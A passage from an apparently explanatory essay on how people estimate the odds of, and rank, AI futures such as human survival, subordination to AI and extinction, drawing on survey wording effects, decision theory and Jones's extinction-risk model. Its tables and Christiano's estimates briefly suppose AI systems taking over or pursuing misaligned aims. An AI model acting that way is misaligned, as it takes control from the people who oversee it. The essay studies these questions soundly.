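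A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three 39 per cent in total, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47 per cent. It rose only to 14 per cent. A third group saw a tree without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, and gave "all other problems" 23 per cent when it should have had 61. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow properly for the missing branches. A cause also seemed more important to people when the researchers split its branch in two.

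Adding an "other" category to a list of AI futures does little to make up for scenarios the list omits. Tegmark's twelve scenarios, for example, don't include a treaty to cap computing power. Someone who divides probability among the twelve and "other" would probably give "other" too little to cover such a treaty, even if they would have rated it fairly likely had it been listed.

### Unpacking a class

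Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If *s*(A) is the support for description A, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

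*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) ÷ [*s*(A) + *s*(B)].

*Unpacking* a description means replacing it with a list of its parts. In the theory, unpacking "natural causes" into "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" can raise its support but not lower it, because the list brings to mind cases people would otherwise overlook. Judging each part separately and adding up the results gives at least as much support as judging the list as a whole.

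Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students to estimate the probability of different causes of death for a randomly chosen American. The students gave natural causes 58 per cent as a single category, but separate estimates for heart disease (22), cancer (18) and other natural causes (33) added up to 73 per cent. The estimate for unnatural causes likewise rose from 32 to 53 per cent when accidents, homicide and the rest were estimated separately. More than 90 per cent of American deaths were natural, so splitting the categories made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes less accurate.

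Unpacking a category can also lower its estimated probability if the examples listed are atypical, as Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" was less likely than death from "disease", perhaps because the examples drew their attention away from heart attacks and cancer.

If someone estimates the chance of each of Critch and Tsimerman's five kinds of killing separately, the total will probably be higher than her single estimate for "AI kills everyone". We can't tell which figure is more accurate, because there are no mortality statistics to check them against. The list may have reminded her of real dangers, or it may have made five remote possibilities vivid enough to seem likely.

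### A third or a quarter

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people's estimates also depend on the number of categories, an effect they called *partition dependence*. They proposed that people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they divided the possibilities in different ways, using both separate events and ranges of a quantity, and participants' estimates moved towards an even spread over whichever categories they saw. People who knew more about the subject showed less bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

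Someone who assigns equal probability to survival, subordination and extinction gives extinction a probability of 1/3. If she instead assigns equal probability to each of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, extinction falls to 1/4, because humans die out in three of them (Conquerors, Descendants and Self-destruction). Subordination stays at 1/3 because it covers four scenarios, and survival rises to 5/12. If she decides that humanity only changes form in Descendants, extinction falls to 1/6.

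Few people spread their belief quite so evenly. A simple way to represent a partial adjustment is

stated probability = *w* × even-spread probability + (1 − *w*) × considered belief,

where *w* is the weight of the starting point. Suppose her considered belief in extinction is 10 per cent and *w* is one half:

| Categories | Even-spread probability of extinction | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
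| Extinction, or anything else | 1/2 | 30% |
| The three-way grouping | 1/3 | 22% |
| Tegmark's twelve scenarios | 3/12 | 17.5% |
| The 51 futures with AGI in *60+ Possible Futures* | 8/51 | 13% |

Her belief is the same in every row, and the weight is invented for illustration.

Spreading probability evenly makes sense for the faces of a die because they are physically alike. AI futures are not alike in this way, and the number of them on a list depends on what its compiler found interesting. People also know very little about these futures, which Fox and Clemen's results suggest makes the bias worse. A questioner can check for the bias by asking the same person for estimates under two different groupings and then asking them to reconcile the answers.

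### Three wordings in the AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted probabilities for AI disaster come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that since 2016 the project has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. The surveys' main question combines extinction with similarly severe "disempowerment", and each respondent has to decide which kinds of AI rule are bad enough to count.

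Combining extinction and subordination matters to anyone who wants to use the answers together with a ranking, because a researcher who answers "10 per cent" could mean mostly extinction or mostly subordination. Ana values subordination at 0.95 on a scale from extinction (0) to survival (1). For her, moving a 10 per cent chance from survival to extinction lowers the expected value by 0.10, while moving it to subordination lowers it by only 0.005.

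In 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, with the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

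The second version describes a narrower event than the first, because AI advances could also cause human extinction without people losing control of AI, for example through a war in which every system obeys its orders. Yet the narrower event received the higher mean estimate. The difference of 3.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the smaller 2022 survey had the same pattern (20.5 against 15.7 per cent).

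This looks like the forecasters' mistake about Poland, with loss of control as the cause that makes the outcome easier to imagine. However, some respondents may have read the second version as asking how bad things would be *if* people couldn't control AI. No respondent contradicted themselves, because none saw more than one version. The third version is also narrower than the first, and its mean is lower, as it should be, but only by 1.8 points.

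Nearly all respondents also answered a question with five categories. They were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among long-run outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the last category a mean of 9 per cent, compared with 14 to 19 per cent in the direct questions. Partition dependence would produce a gap in this direction, because it pulls estimates towards an even split, which is 20 per cent with five categories and 50 per cent with a yes/no question. But the direct questions describe slightly different outcomes, so the gap can't all be attributed to the number of categories.

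The 2016 survey used the same five categories, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, from best to worst. Each respondent's answers had to total 100 per cent, but the medians total only 80 because the medians for different categories come from different people. The five medians therefore do not form a single forecast.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the surveys by pointing out that the 2023 respondents gave a median of 5 per cent for three wordings of a question about something like extinction, and 10 per cent for a fourth. This is good evidence that the typical respondent puts the chance of such an outcome at 5 per cent or more, but it doesn't show how much of that chance is extinction.

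Wording had a larger effect elsewhere in the 2023 survey. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but not until 2116 for all *occupations*. AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates are so far apart. One possibility is that the respondents asked about occupations had just considered particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and these examples made full automation seem harder. *Thousands of AI Authors* also cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other rare events.

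### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the mean was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. Across all three wordings, the mean among 1,489 people was 18.2 per cent. Fifty-one per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

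The median for the general question had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only from 16.2 to 18.3. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small share of them change their answers. They also disagree widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers run from 1 to 25 per cent, which he takes as a sign that the field can't agree on anything.

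About a tenth of the people invited took part, which could bias the results if those worried about AI were keener to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. The opposite bias is also possible. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies, some of whom give high estimates, were probably underrepresented. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is a much stronger claim than the survey's similar-sounding median, because it leaves out disempowerment and everything after the 2030s. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* describes forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population,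 and most such disasters would leave billions of people alive.

Even the format of the answers can affect probability estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the general AI Impacts question to the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

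The midpoints of the seven ranges average 50 per cent, so people who ticked boxes at random would have produced nearly the same starting mean. The audience may still have had real opinions. They had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and the added instruction probably raised their estimates too. Kestin and Soares list all of these among the possible reasons for the difference from AI researchers. But the ranges make the starting figure hard to interpret, and they put people who thought the risk was 0.1 per cent in the same box as people who thought it was 4 per cent.

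### Christiano's several probabilities of doom

Researchers often ask one another for a "p(doom)", a single probability that AI leads to disaster. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained in a 2023 post, *My Views on "Doom"*, why he had given different answers at different times. The word covers several outcomes, so he estimated them separately:

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
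| AI takes over, soon or eventually | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. His outcomes overlap. Of the 20 per cent for mass death, 11 points come from an AI takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46 per cent combines takeover (22), deaths from other causes (9) and other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia (15). So he could honestly have answered 11, 20, 22 or 46 per cent, depending on which outcomes the question covered. He also warned that the numbers were rough guesses.

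Christiano's classes don't match the three-way grouping either. Most humans could die without humanity going extinct. Half of his takeover probability is for takeovers that don't kill most people within ten years, which are closest to subordination. A permanent human dictatorship would be part of the 46 per cent but would count as survival in the three-way grouping. Chivers (September 2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This suggests more urgency, but it can't be compared with his 2023 figures because it has no number and concerns a shorter period.

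### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Some scenario writers avoid these problems by giving no probabilities, as Wack did at Shell and the Centre for Future Generations did for AI. Climate researchers argued about this choice in *Nature* in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 without saying which were more likely. It then projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by the end of the century.

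Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected that policymakers need to know whether warming of 5.8 °C is a serious prospect or a remote one. If the experts won't estimate the odds, he argued, readers will do it with less knowledge. For example, readers might treat every scenario as equally likely, and their estimates would then depend on how many scenarios of each kind the experts happened to write.

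Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, and the twenty-first century cannot be repeated. Emissions depend on people's choices, including how they respond to the scenarios. They thought assigning probabilities to the scenarios would suggest false precision and hide how much is unknown.

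Later events gave Schneider some support, because readers supplied their own probability for a newer scenario with very high emissions, and it was too high. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020 that many researchers and journalists had treated this scenario as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible.

Distinguishing scenarios from outcome classes resolves part of the disagreement. A scenario that specifies a century of population, technology and politics is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so its probability is close to zero and not very informative. An outcome class such as "warming above 4 °C" or "extinction" covers many trajectories, so its probability can be useful even if it is only a careful guess.

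Forecasters sometimes sort possible futures into categories by asking which of several scenarios the future will resemble most. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its panel of AI experts, asking them to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented the answer for its "rapid" scenario, 23 per cent, as an ordinary probability, then corrected the wording after criticism. A predicted share can differ greatly from a probability. If every expert were sure that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The list of scenarios also matters. Because a future counts towards whichever scenario is closest, adding a fourth scenario to a list of three could take probability from the others without anyone changing their expectations.

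Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about choice is harder to answer, and it applies strongly to AI. Two researchers who agree completely about how dangerous the technology is could still put the probability of extinction at 5 and 40 per cent, if the first expects governments to step in and the second doesn't. Conditional probabilities can separate the danger of the technology from the chance that governments intervene, and Kestin and Soares's instruction to assume unimpeded development is a step in that direction. A government considering a ban would also need an estimate of the risk with the ban in place, which Kestin and Soares didn't ask for.

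## What it takes to rank groups of outcomes

A government with good estimates of the risks would still need to know how bad each outcome is compared with the others. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions a ranking must meet before it can guide decisions. These conditions are harder to meet for classes of futures than for single futures.

### Completeness and transitivity

Write A ⪰ B when a person judges A to be at least as good as B, A ≻ B when she judges it better, and A ~ B when she judges the two equally good. Her judgements form a ranking if they meet two conditions:

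- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A.
- *Transitivity*: if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C.

Completeness is the more doubtful of the two when the outcomes are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone comparing prosperous cities under AI rule with farmers in the ruins may likewise be unable to rank them, perhaps because the two are incomparable. Many theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and allow gaps in a ranking, as long as the person could fill them without contradicting herself.

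People can easily violate transitivity because different comparisons bring different features to mind. Suppose Carla prefers a human dictatorship to a kind AI guardian because she is thinking about who rules. She prefers the guardian to a peaceful end in which AI successors replace humanity because she is thinking about whether people live. But comparing the successors with the dictatorship makes her think about misery, and she prefers the successors, so whichever future she picks, she would rather have one of the others.

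Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, think preferences like Carla's can be reasonable. John Broome replies that the value of a fully described outcome can't depend on what someone happens to compare it with. There is also the *money pump* argument, which says that a person with Carla's preferences would pay to swap each option for the next until she was back where she started, with less money. Nobody can trade whole futures, but a legislature with such preferences could waste a lot of money moving between policies. (Majority votes can also produce cycles when no individual voter has one.)

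### What the lottery axioms add

Ana's value of 0.95 for subordination, with extinction at 0 and survival at 1, depended on the assumption that she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what justifies this assumption. They applied completeness and transitivity to lotteries and added two axioms:

- *Independence*: if A ⪰ B, then for any C, a lottery between A and C is at least as good as the same lottery with B in place of A.
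- *Continuity*: if A ⪰ B ⪰ C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* *u*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Her choices among lotteries determine these numbers except for the zero point and the unit, so anyone can replace *u* with *a* × *u* + *b*, where *a* is positive. Ana's values of 0, 0.95 and 1 could also be −100, 90 and 100. A negative number therefore means "worse than extinction" only if extinction is set at zero.

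The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous challenge to independence in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many prefer the chance of $2,500. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires people to choose the same way both times.

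People could easily make the same pair of choices about extinction, paying more to reduce the risk from 1 per cent to zero than from 67 to 66 per cent. Philosophers such as Lara Buchak have developed theories that allow this, but only by giving up simple averaging.

### Outcomes too bad to risk

Continuity implies that some gamble between survival and extinction is exactly as good as subordination. Someone who would accept no risk of extinction, however small, to escape subordination has to reject continuity. She prefers certain survival to subordination, but she prefers subordination to any gamble that carries a risk of extinction. She is therefore never indifferent between subordination and one of these gambles, so subordination has no place on Ana's scale.

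The usual defence of continuity is that people take such gambles all the time. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) quotes a 1966 passage in which the economist Kenneth Arrow considered an action that gains one cent but carries an extremely small risk of death. Continuity implies that, if the risk is small enough, taking the action is better than safely gaining nothing. Arrow admitted that this may sound outrageous, but thought it reasonable on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note.

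The analogy with extinction is imperfect because a person who crosses the street risks her own life for her own gain, while a laboratory that risks extinction also endangers people who never agreed to it. Someone could accept continuity for her own death but reject it for human extinction.

The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a person who rejects continuity but keeps the other three axioms can still rank outcomes consistently, though she may need a list of numbers for each outcome instead of one. She compares lists the way a dictionary orders words, looking at the second number only if the first numbers are equal, which is called a *lexicographic* ranking. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study the case of a single "infinitely bad" outcome. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any lottery with a positive chance of that outcome is worse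 than every lottery without it. The first number is then the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second is the expected value of everything else.

Suppose one policy gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of avoiding extinction, followed by a miserable existence. Another gives a chance lower by one in a trillion, followed by universal prosperity. A person who ranks safety first, and considers quality of life only to break ties, has to choose the miserable policy. Orri Stefánsson criticised such lexicographic theories in 2024 for this sensitivity to trivial differences, and Daniel Steel, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches defended them in 2025. The problem is severe for AI because almost any policy probably changes the risk of extinction slightly, so quality of life would almost never affect the ranking. Nobody can estimate the risk to one part in a trillion either. And if humans are certain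 to die out eventually, every policy has the same chance of avoiding extinction, so putting safety first has no effect unless the rule specifies a period. The rule may still be a rough guide for officials who can only tell large risks from small ones.

Other people reject continuity for extreme suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* discusses the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld's view that extreme suffering of a certain intensity and duration takes priority over any amount of mild suffering. A common objection uses a series of pains, from mild to extreme, each slightly worse than the last. If enough of each pain can outweigh the next, it seems that enough mild pain must outweigh the extreme one. The paper gives a formal counterexample, in which enough of one pain can outweigh a single case of the next, but not the many cases needed to outweigh the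 pain after that.

### When the outcomes are sets

Survival and subordination are sets of trajectories, and a person's ranking of the members doesn't automatically give her a ranking of the sets.

A person can rank one group of outcomes above another without forecasting which outcome will occur if the worst outcome in the first group is better than the best in the second. For example, someone who thinks the worst future under human control is better than the best one under AI control can rank survival above subordination without a forecast. But someone who prefers a kind AI guardian to a cruel human dictator can't rank the two groups this way, because they overlap in value.

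The ranking also depends on who picks the final outcome from each set. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, distinguish between *opportunity sets*, from which the person doing the ranking picks the outcome herself, and *complete uncertainty*, in which she has no influence over which outcome occurs. Bad options do no harm in an opportunity set because she can ignore them. Some people may rank survival first because they think of it as an opportunity set, expecting that humans who keep control will choose something good. But those humans may not choose what the person doing the ranking would, so complete uncertainty describes nearly everyone's situation more accurately.

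### The Kannai–Peleg theorem

One might hope for a general rule that turns any ranking of outcomes into a ranking of sets, without probabilities. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that no such rule can satisfy two plausible conditions. Geist and Endriss state them as follows, where A and B are non-empty sets of outcomes and A ∪ {*x*} is the set A with outcome *x* added:

- *Dominance*: if *x* is better than every member of A, then A ∪ {*x*} ≻ A. If *x* is worse than every member of A, then A ≻ A ∪ {*x*}.
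- *Independence*: if A ≻ B and *x* is in neither set, then A ∪ {*x*} ⪰ B ∪ {*x*}.

Under this independence condition, adding the same outcome to two sets can't reverse a preference between them, although it may produce a tie. The condition is separate from the independence axiom for lotteries.

**Theorem (Kannai and Peleg).** Let X be a set of at least six outcomes, ranked from best to worst without ties. No complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty subsets of X satisfies both dominance and independence.

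Together, the two conditions imply that a set is exactly as good as the pair made up of its best and worst members. Starting with the worst member alone, suppose we add the others in ascending order, stopping before the best. By dominance, each addition improves the set, so the result is better than the worst member alone. If we then add the best member to both, independence implies that the full set is at least as good as the pair. The same argument, starting with the best member and adding the others in descending order, shows that the pair is at least as good as the full set, so the two are equally good.

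Now take six outcomes, with *x*₁ the best and *x*₆ the worst, and compare {*x*₃} with {*x*₂, *x*₅}.

1. Suppose {*x*₃} is better. Adding *x*₆ to both gives {*x*₃, *x*₆} ⪰ {*x*₂, *x*₅, *x*₆}. Only the best and worst members matter, so we can fill in the outcomes between them: {*x*₃, *x*₄, *x*₅, *x*₆} ⪰ {*x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, *x*₅, *x*₆}. This contradicts dominance, because adding *x*₂ should have improved the set.
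2. So {*x*₂, *x*₅} ⪰ {*x*₃}. By dominance, {*x*₃} ≻ {*x*₃, *x*₄} ≻ {*x*₄}, and therefore {*x*₂, *x*₅} ≻ {*x*₄}. Adding *x*₁ to both and filling in gives {*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, *x*₅} ⪰ {*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄}. This also contradicts dominance, because adding *x*₅ should have made the set worse.

*Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) notes that a ranking can satisfy both conditions when there are five outcomes or fewer, so six is the smallest number for which the theorem holds. But if independence has to preserve strict preferences, rather than letting them become ties, three outcomes are enough for a contradiction. If flourishing is preferred to a guardian, and a guardian to a zoo, then {flourishing} is better than {flourishing, guardian} by dominance. Adding the zoo to both sets makes {flourishing, zoo} better than all three together. But {guardian, zoo} is also better than {zoo} by dominance,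 and adding flourishing to both makes all three together better than {flourishing, zoo}.

A person can rank survival, subordination and extinction in any order without violating either condition, because the three classes don't overlap and so neither condition applies to them directly. The theorem rules out a method for ranking all 63 non-empty subsets of the six outcomes, and its proof relies on comparing many that overlap. Such a method would let a reader adjust her ranking when one author counts Tegmark's Gatekeeper as subordination and another counts it as survival. Leaving some sets out of the ranking can sometimes avoid the contradiction, but excluding sets that contain both the best and the worst of the six outcomes wouldn't help, because the proof never uses them.

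A ranking can satisfy some other pairs of conditions, such as independence and a weaker form of dominance that applies only to single outcomes and pairs of outcomes. But Geist and Endriss used a computer to search combinations of 20 conditions from the literature, for up to eight outcomes, and found 84 impossibility results.

### Adding probabilities

The natural way out is to use how likely each member of a class is. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a class is the average value of its members, weighted by their probability given that the class occurs:

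value of class = Σ (value of member × probability of member, given the class).

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and survival has only two members, human flourishing (100) and human dictatorship (−20). Subordination also has two members, benign guardianship (60) and a human zoo (−10). Someone thinks that if humans keep control, the chance of flourishing is 20 per cent, and that if AI takes control, guardianship and the zoo are equally likely. Then

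survival = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−20) = 4,

subordination = 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−10) = 25.

She ranks subordination first. Suppose she then reads some history, becomes more hopeful about human government, and raises her estimate of the chance of flourishing to 60 per cent. Survival is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−20) = 52, so she now ranks it above subordination, even though she values each future exactly as before. She ranks survival above subordination whenever her estimate is above 37.5 per cent, and if it were below about 17 per cent, she would rank even extinction above survival.

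This method satisfies dominance as long as every member has some chance of occurring, but it violates independence. Suppose that, after her change of mind, she gives flourishing a probability of 30 per cent, dictatorship 20, guardianship 10 and the zoo 10, leaving 30 for extinction. Guardianship alone (60) is better than survival (52). But if we add the zoo to both, guardianship falls to 25 and survival only to about 42. The zoo makes up half the probability of the smaller set but only a sixth of the larger one's, so it lowers the smaller set's value more. That seems right, which suggests that independence is the condition to give up.

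A ranking of classes therefore reflects beliefs about what is likely as well as values. Two people who agree about how good every future is can still rank the classes differently because they disagree about human nature or AI, and people can also give the same ranking for opposite reasons. The ranking can change when an outcome becomes impossible, which a pure preference shouldn't do. For example, if human flourishing became impossible, the value of survival would fall to −20. The probabilities also depend on how the class comes about. Survival after a successful treaty may be much more likely to go well than survival after one country has seized every AI laboratory, so the same person could reasonably rank survival first in one policy debate and second in another.

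### A ranking of twelve endgames

*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a personal ranking posted online, shows how much overlap there can be. It uses a tree of yes/no questions, such as whether AI takes over and whether most people would prefer to be alive, to sort outcomes into categories, then ranks them from best to worst. The table applies the three-way grouping to these categories. "ASI" means artificial superintelligence.

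| Place | Category | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASI Eutopia | A few firms control aligned AI, society sets its values, and animals and possibly conscious AIs count too | survival |
| 2 | Decentralised ASI | Many groups, or everyone, control superintelligences | survival |
| 3 | No ASI | Humanity doesn't build superintelligence | survival |
| 4 | Semi-Aligned ASI | As in 1, but only humans benefit | survival |
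| 5 | ASI Aligned to Creators | A company or government controls aligned AI for itself | survival |
| 6 | Misaligned AI without Takeover | AI has the wrong aims but doesn't seize control | survival |
| 7 | AI Takeover with positive externalities | AI rules and people benefit | subordination |
| 8 | AI Tyranny | AI rules and people live worse than today | subordination |
| 9 | Major Catastrophe | Disaster destroys much of civilisation | survival |
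| 10 | Everyone dies | The population falls by more than 99.9 per cent | extinction |
| 11 | S-Risk | AI rules people who would prefer to die | subordination |
| 12 | Hyper risk | AI deliberately maximises human suffering | subordination |

Of the three comparisons between classes, only survival over extinction holds for every category. Major Catastrophe, a survival category, ranks below two kinds of subordination. Extinction also ranks below two kinds of subordination, but above the other two, so the author's ranking of twelve categories doesn't determine whether subordination as a class is better than extinction.

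Probabilities could be used to rank the class of subordination outcomes against extinction, but only along with cardinal values, which the author doesn't give. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the four kinds of subordination have values of 50, 10, −100 (S-Risk) and −10,000 (Hyper risk), with probabilities of 50, 45, 4.9 and 0.1 per cent. The class then has an expected value of 14.6, which is better than extinction. If the probability of Hyper risk rises to 0.3 per cent and that of S-Risk falls to 4.7 per cent, the expected value drops to −5.2, which is worse than extinction. The author calls Hyper risk extremely unlikely, but even a tiny change in its probability can decide the ranking. For a person who gives absolute priority to avoiding extreme suffering, any chance of it would put subordination below extinction.

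Even the safe comparison is less certain than it appears in the table. The author concedes that each category covers a broad set of worlds and that many of these overlap in moral value. For example, how good life is in the fifth category depends on what the creators want, and sufficiently cruel creators could make it worse than extinction. The author handles this by estimating the average person's quality of life in each world, which is a reasonable shortcut but relies on a guess about which worlds are typical.

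A reader commented that most people would seriously underestimate how broad the categories are, and thought one fictional world belonged in seventh place but could also fit in eighth, tenth or eleventh. The reader also objected that Major Catastrophe is an event, from which humanity might recover into one of the better categories. The author agreed that this category was an outlier and explained that many of the endgames were meant to last a few centuries or a millennium, not forever. If recovery is likely, ninth place seems too low for Major Catastrophe.

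### How much risk of extinction is prosperity worth?

A model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones shows how much depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the wealth that AI could bring. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones represents this with a standard utility function,

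*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

where *c* is consumption per person, *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death, and death has utility 0. The number γ (gamma) measures the curvature of utility. When γ is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When γ is greater than 1, utility can never exceed *ū*, however rich people become.

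In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but also brings a yearly risk of extinction, and society decides how long to run it. One more year is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth,

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this value at about 6 in the United States today, based on $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of roughly $40,000 per person. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, society should keep going until the value reaches 10.

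With logarithmic utility, the value of life reaches 10 after consumption has risen 55-fold, so society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the value of life reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57 per cent, so society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society shouldn't run the AI at all in any of these cases. Jones calls both yearly risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

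A richer version calculates the highest extinction risk worth taking, so no one has to guess the risk. It treats extinction as a one-time gamble when society adopts AI, and assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
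|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The order is the same in all three rows, with a rich future best, an ordinary one second and extinction last. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the future with 10 per cent growth is 1, the future without AI is worth 0.65 in the first row, 0.951 in the second and 0.981 in the third. A person with almost logarithmic utility would therefore accept a 20 per cent risk of extinction, while a person whose γ is 2 would reject a 5 per cent risk.

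When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth little more than rapid growth, because utility is already close to its upper limit. Longer lives make a much bigger difference. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and as Jones points out, a lower chance of dying is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, cutting the discount rate (net of births) from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. The last figure is so high partly because the model adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives mean more people alive at any time. People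 who don't think a larger population is better in itself have less reason to accept that figure.

The model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the first much worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk. His model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous.

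The model also leaves out subordination. People in it care only about how much they consume and how long they live, so a rich society under AI rule is worth as much as one that governs itself. Suppose instead that people are subordinate to AI in half of the futures in which they survive it, and that someone values those futures at 0.8 of equivalent ones under human control. The futures in which people survive are then worth 0.9 on average. For a person with almost logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable risk of extinction with 10 per cent growth falls from 35 to about 28 per cent. For a person with a γ of 2, the future without AI is worth 0.951, which is more than 0.9, so that person should turn down AI even if it carried no risk of extinction.

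## Whether extinction, subordination and survival can be compared in value

Someone who ranks survival above subordination can ask which group of people would live better. She can't ask this when she ranks subordination above extinction. Life under AI rule may be good or bad for the people living it, but after extinction there is nobody for whom anything is good or bad. Ana put extinction at the bottom of her scale, as most people probably would, but some philosophers doubt that an empty world can be worse than a populated one.

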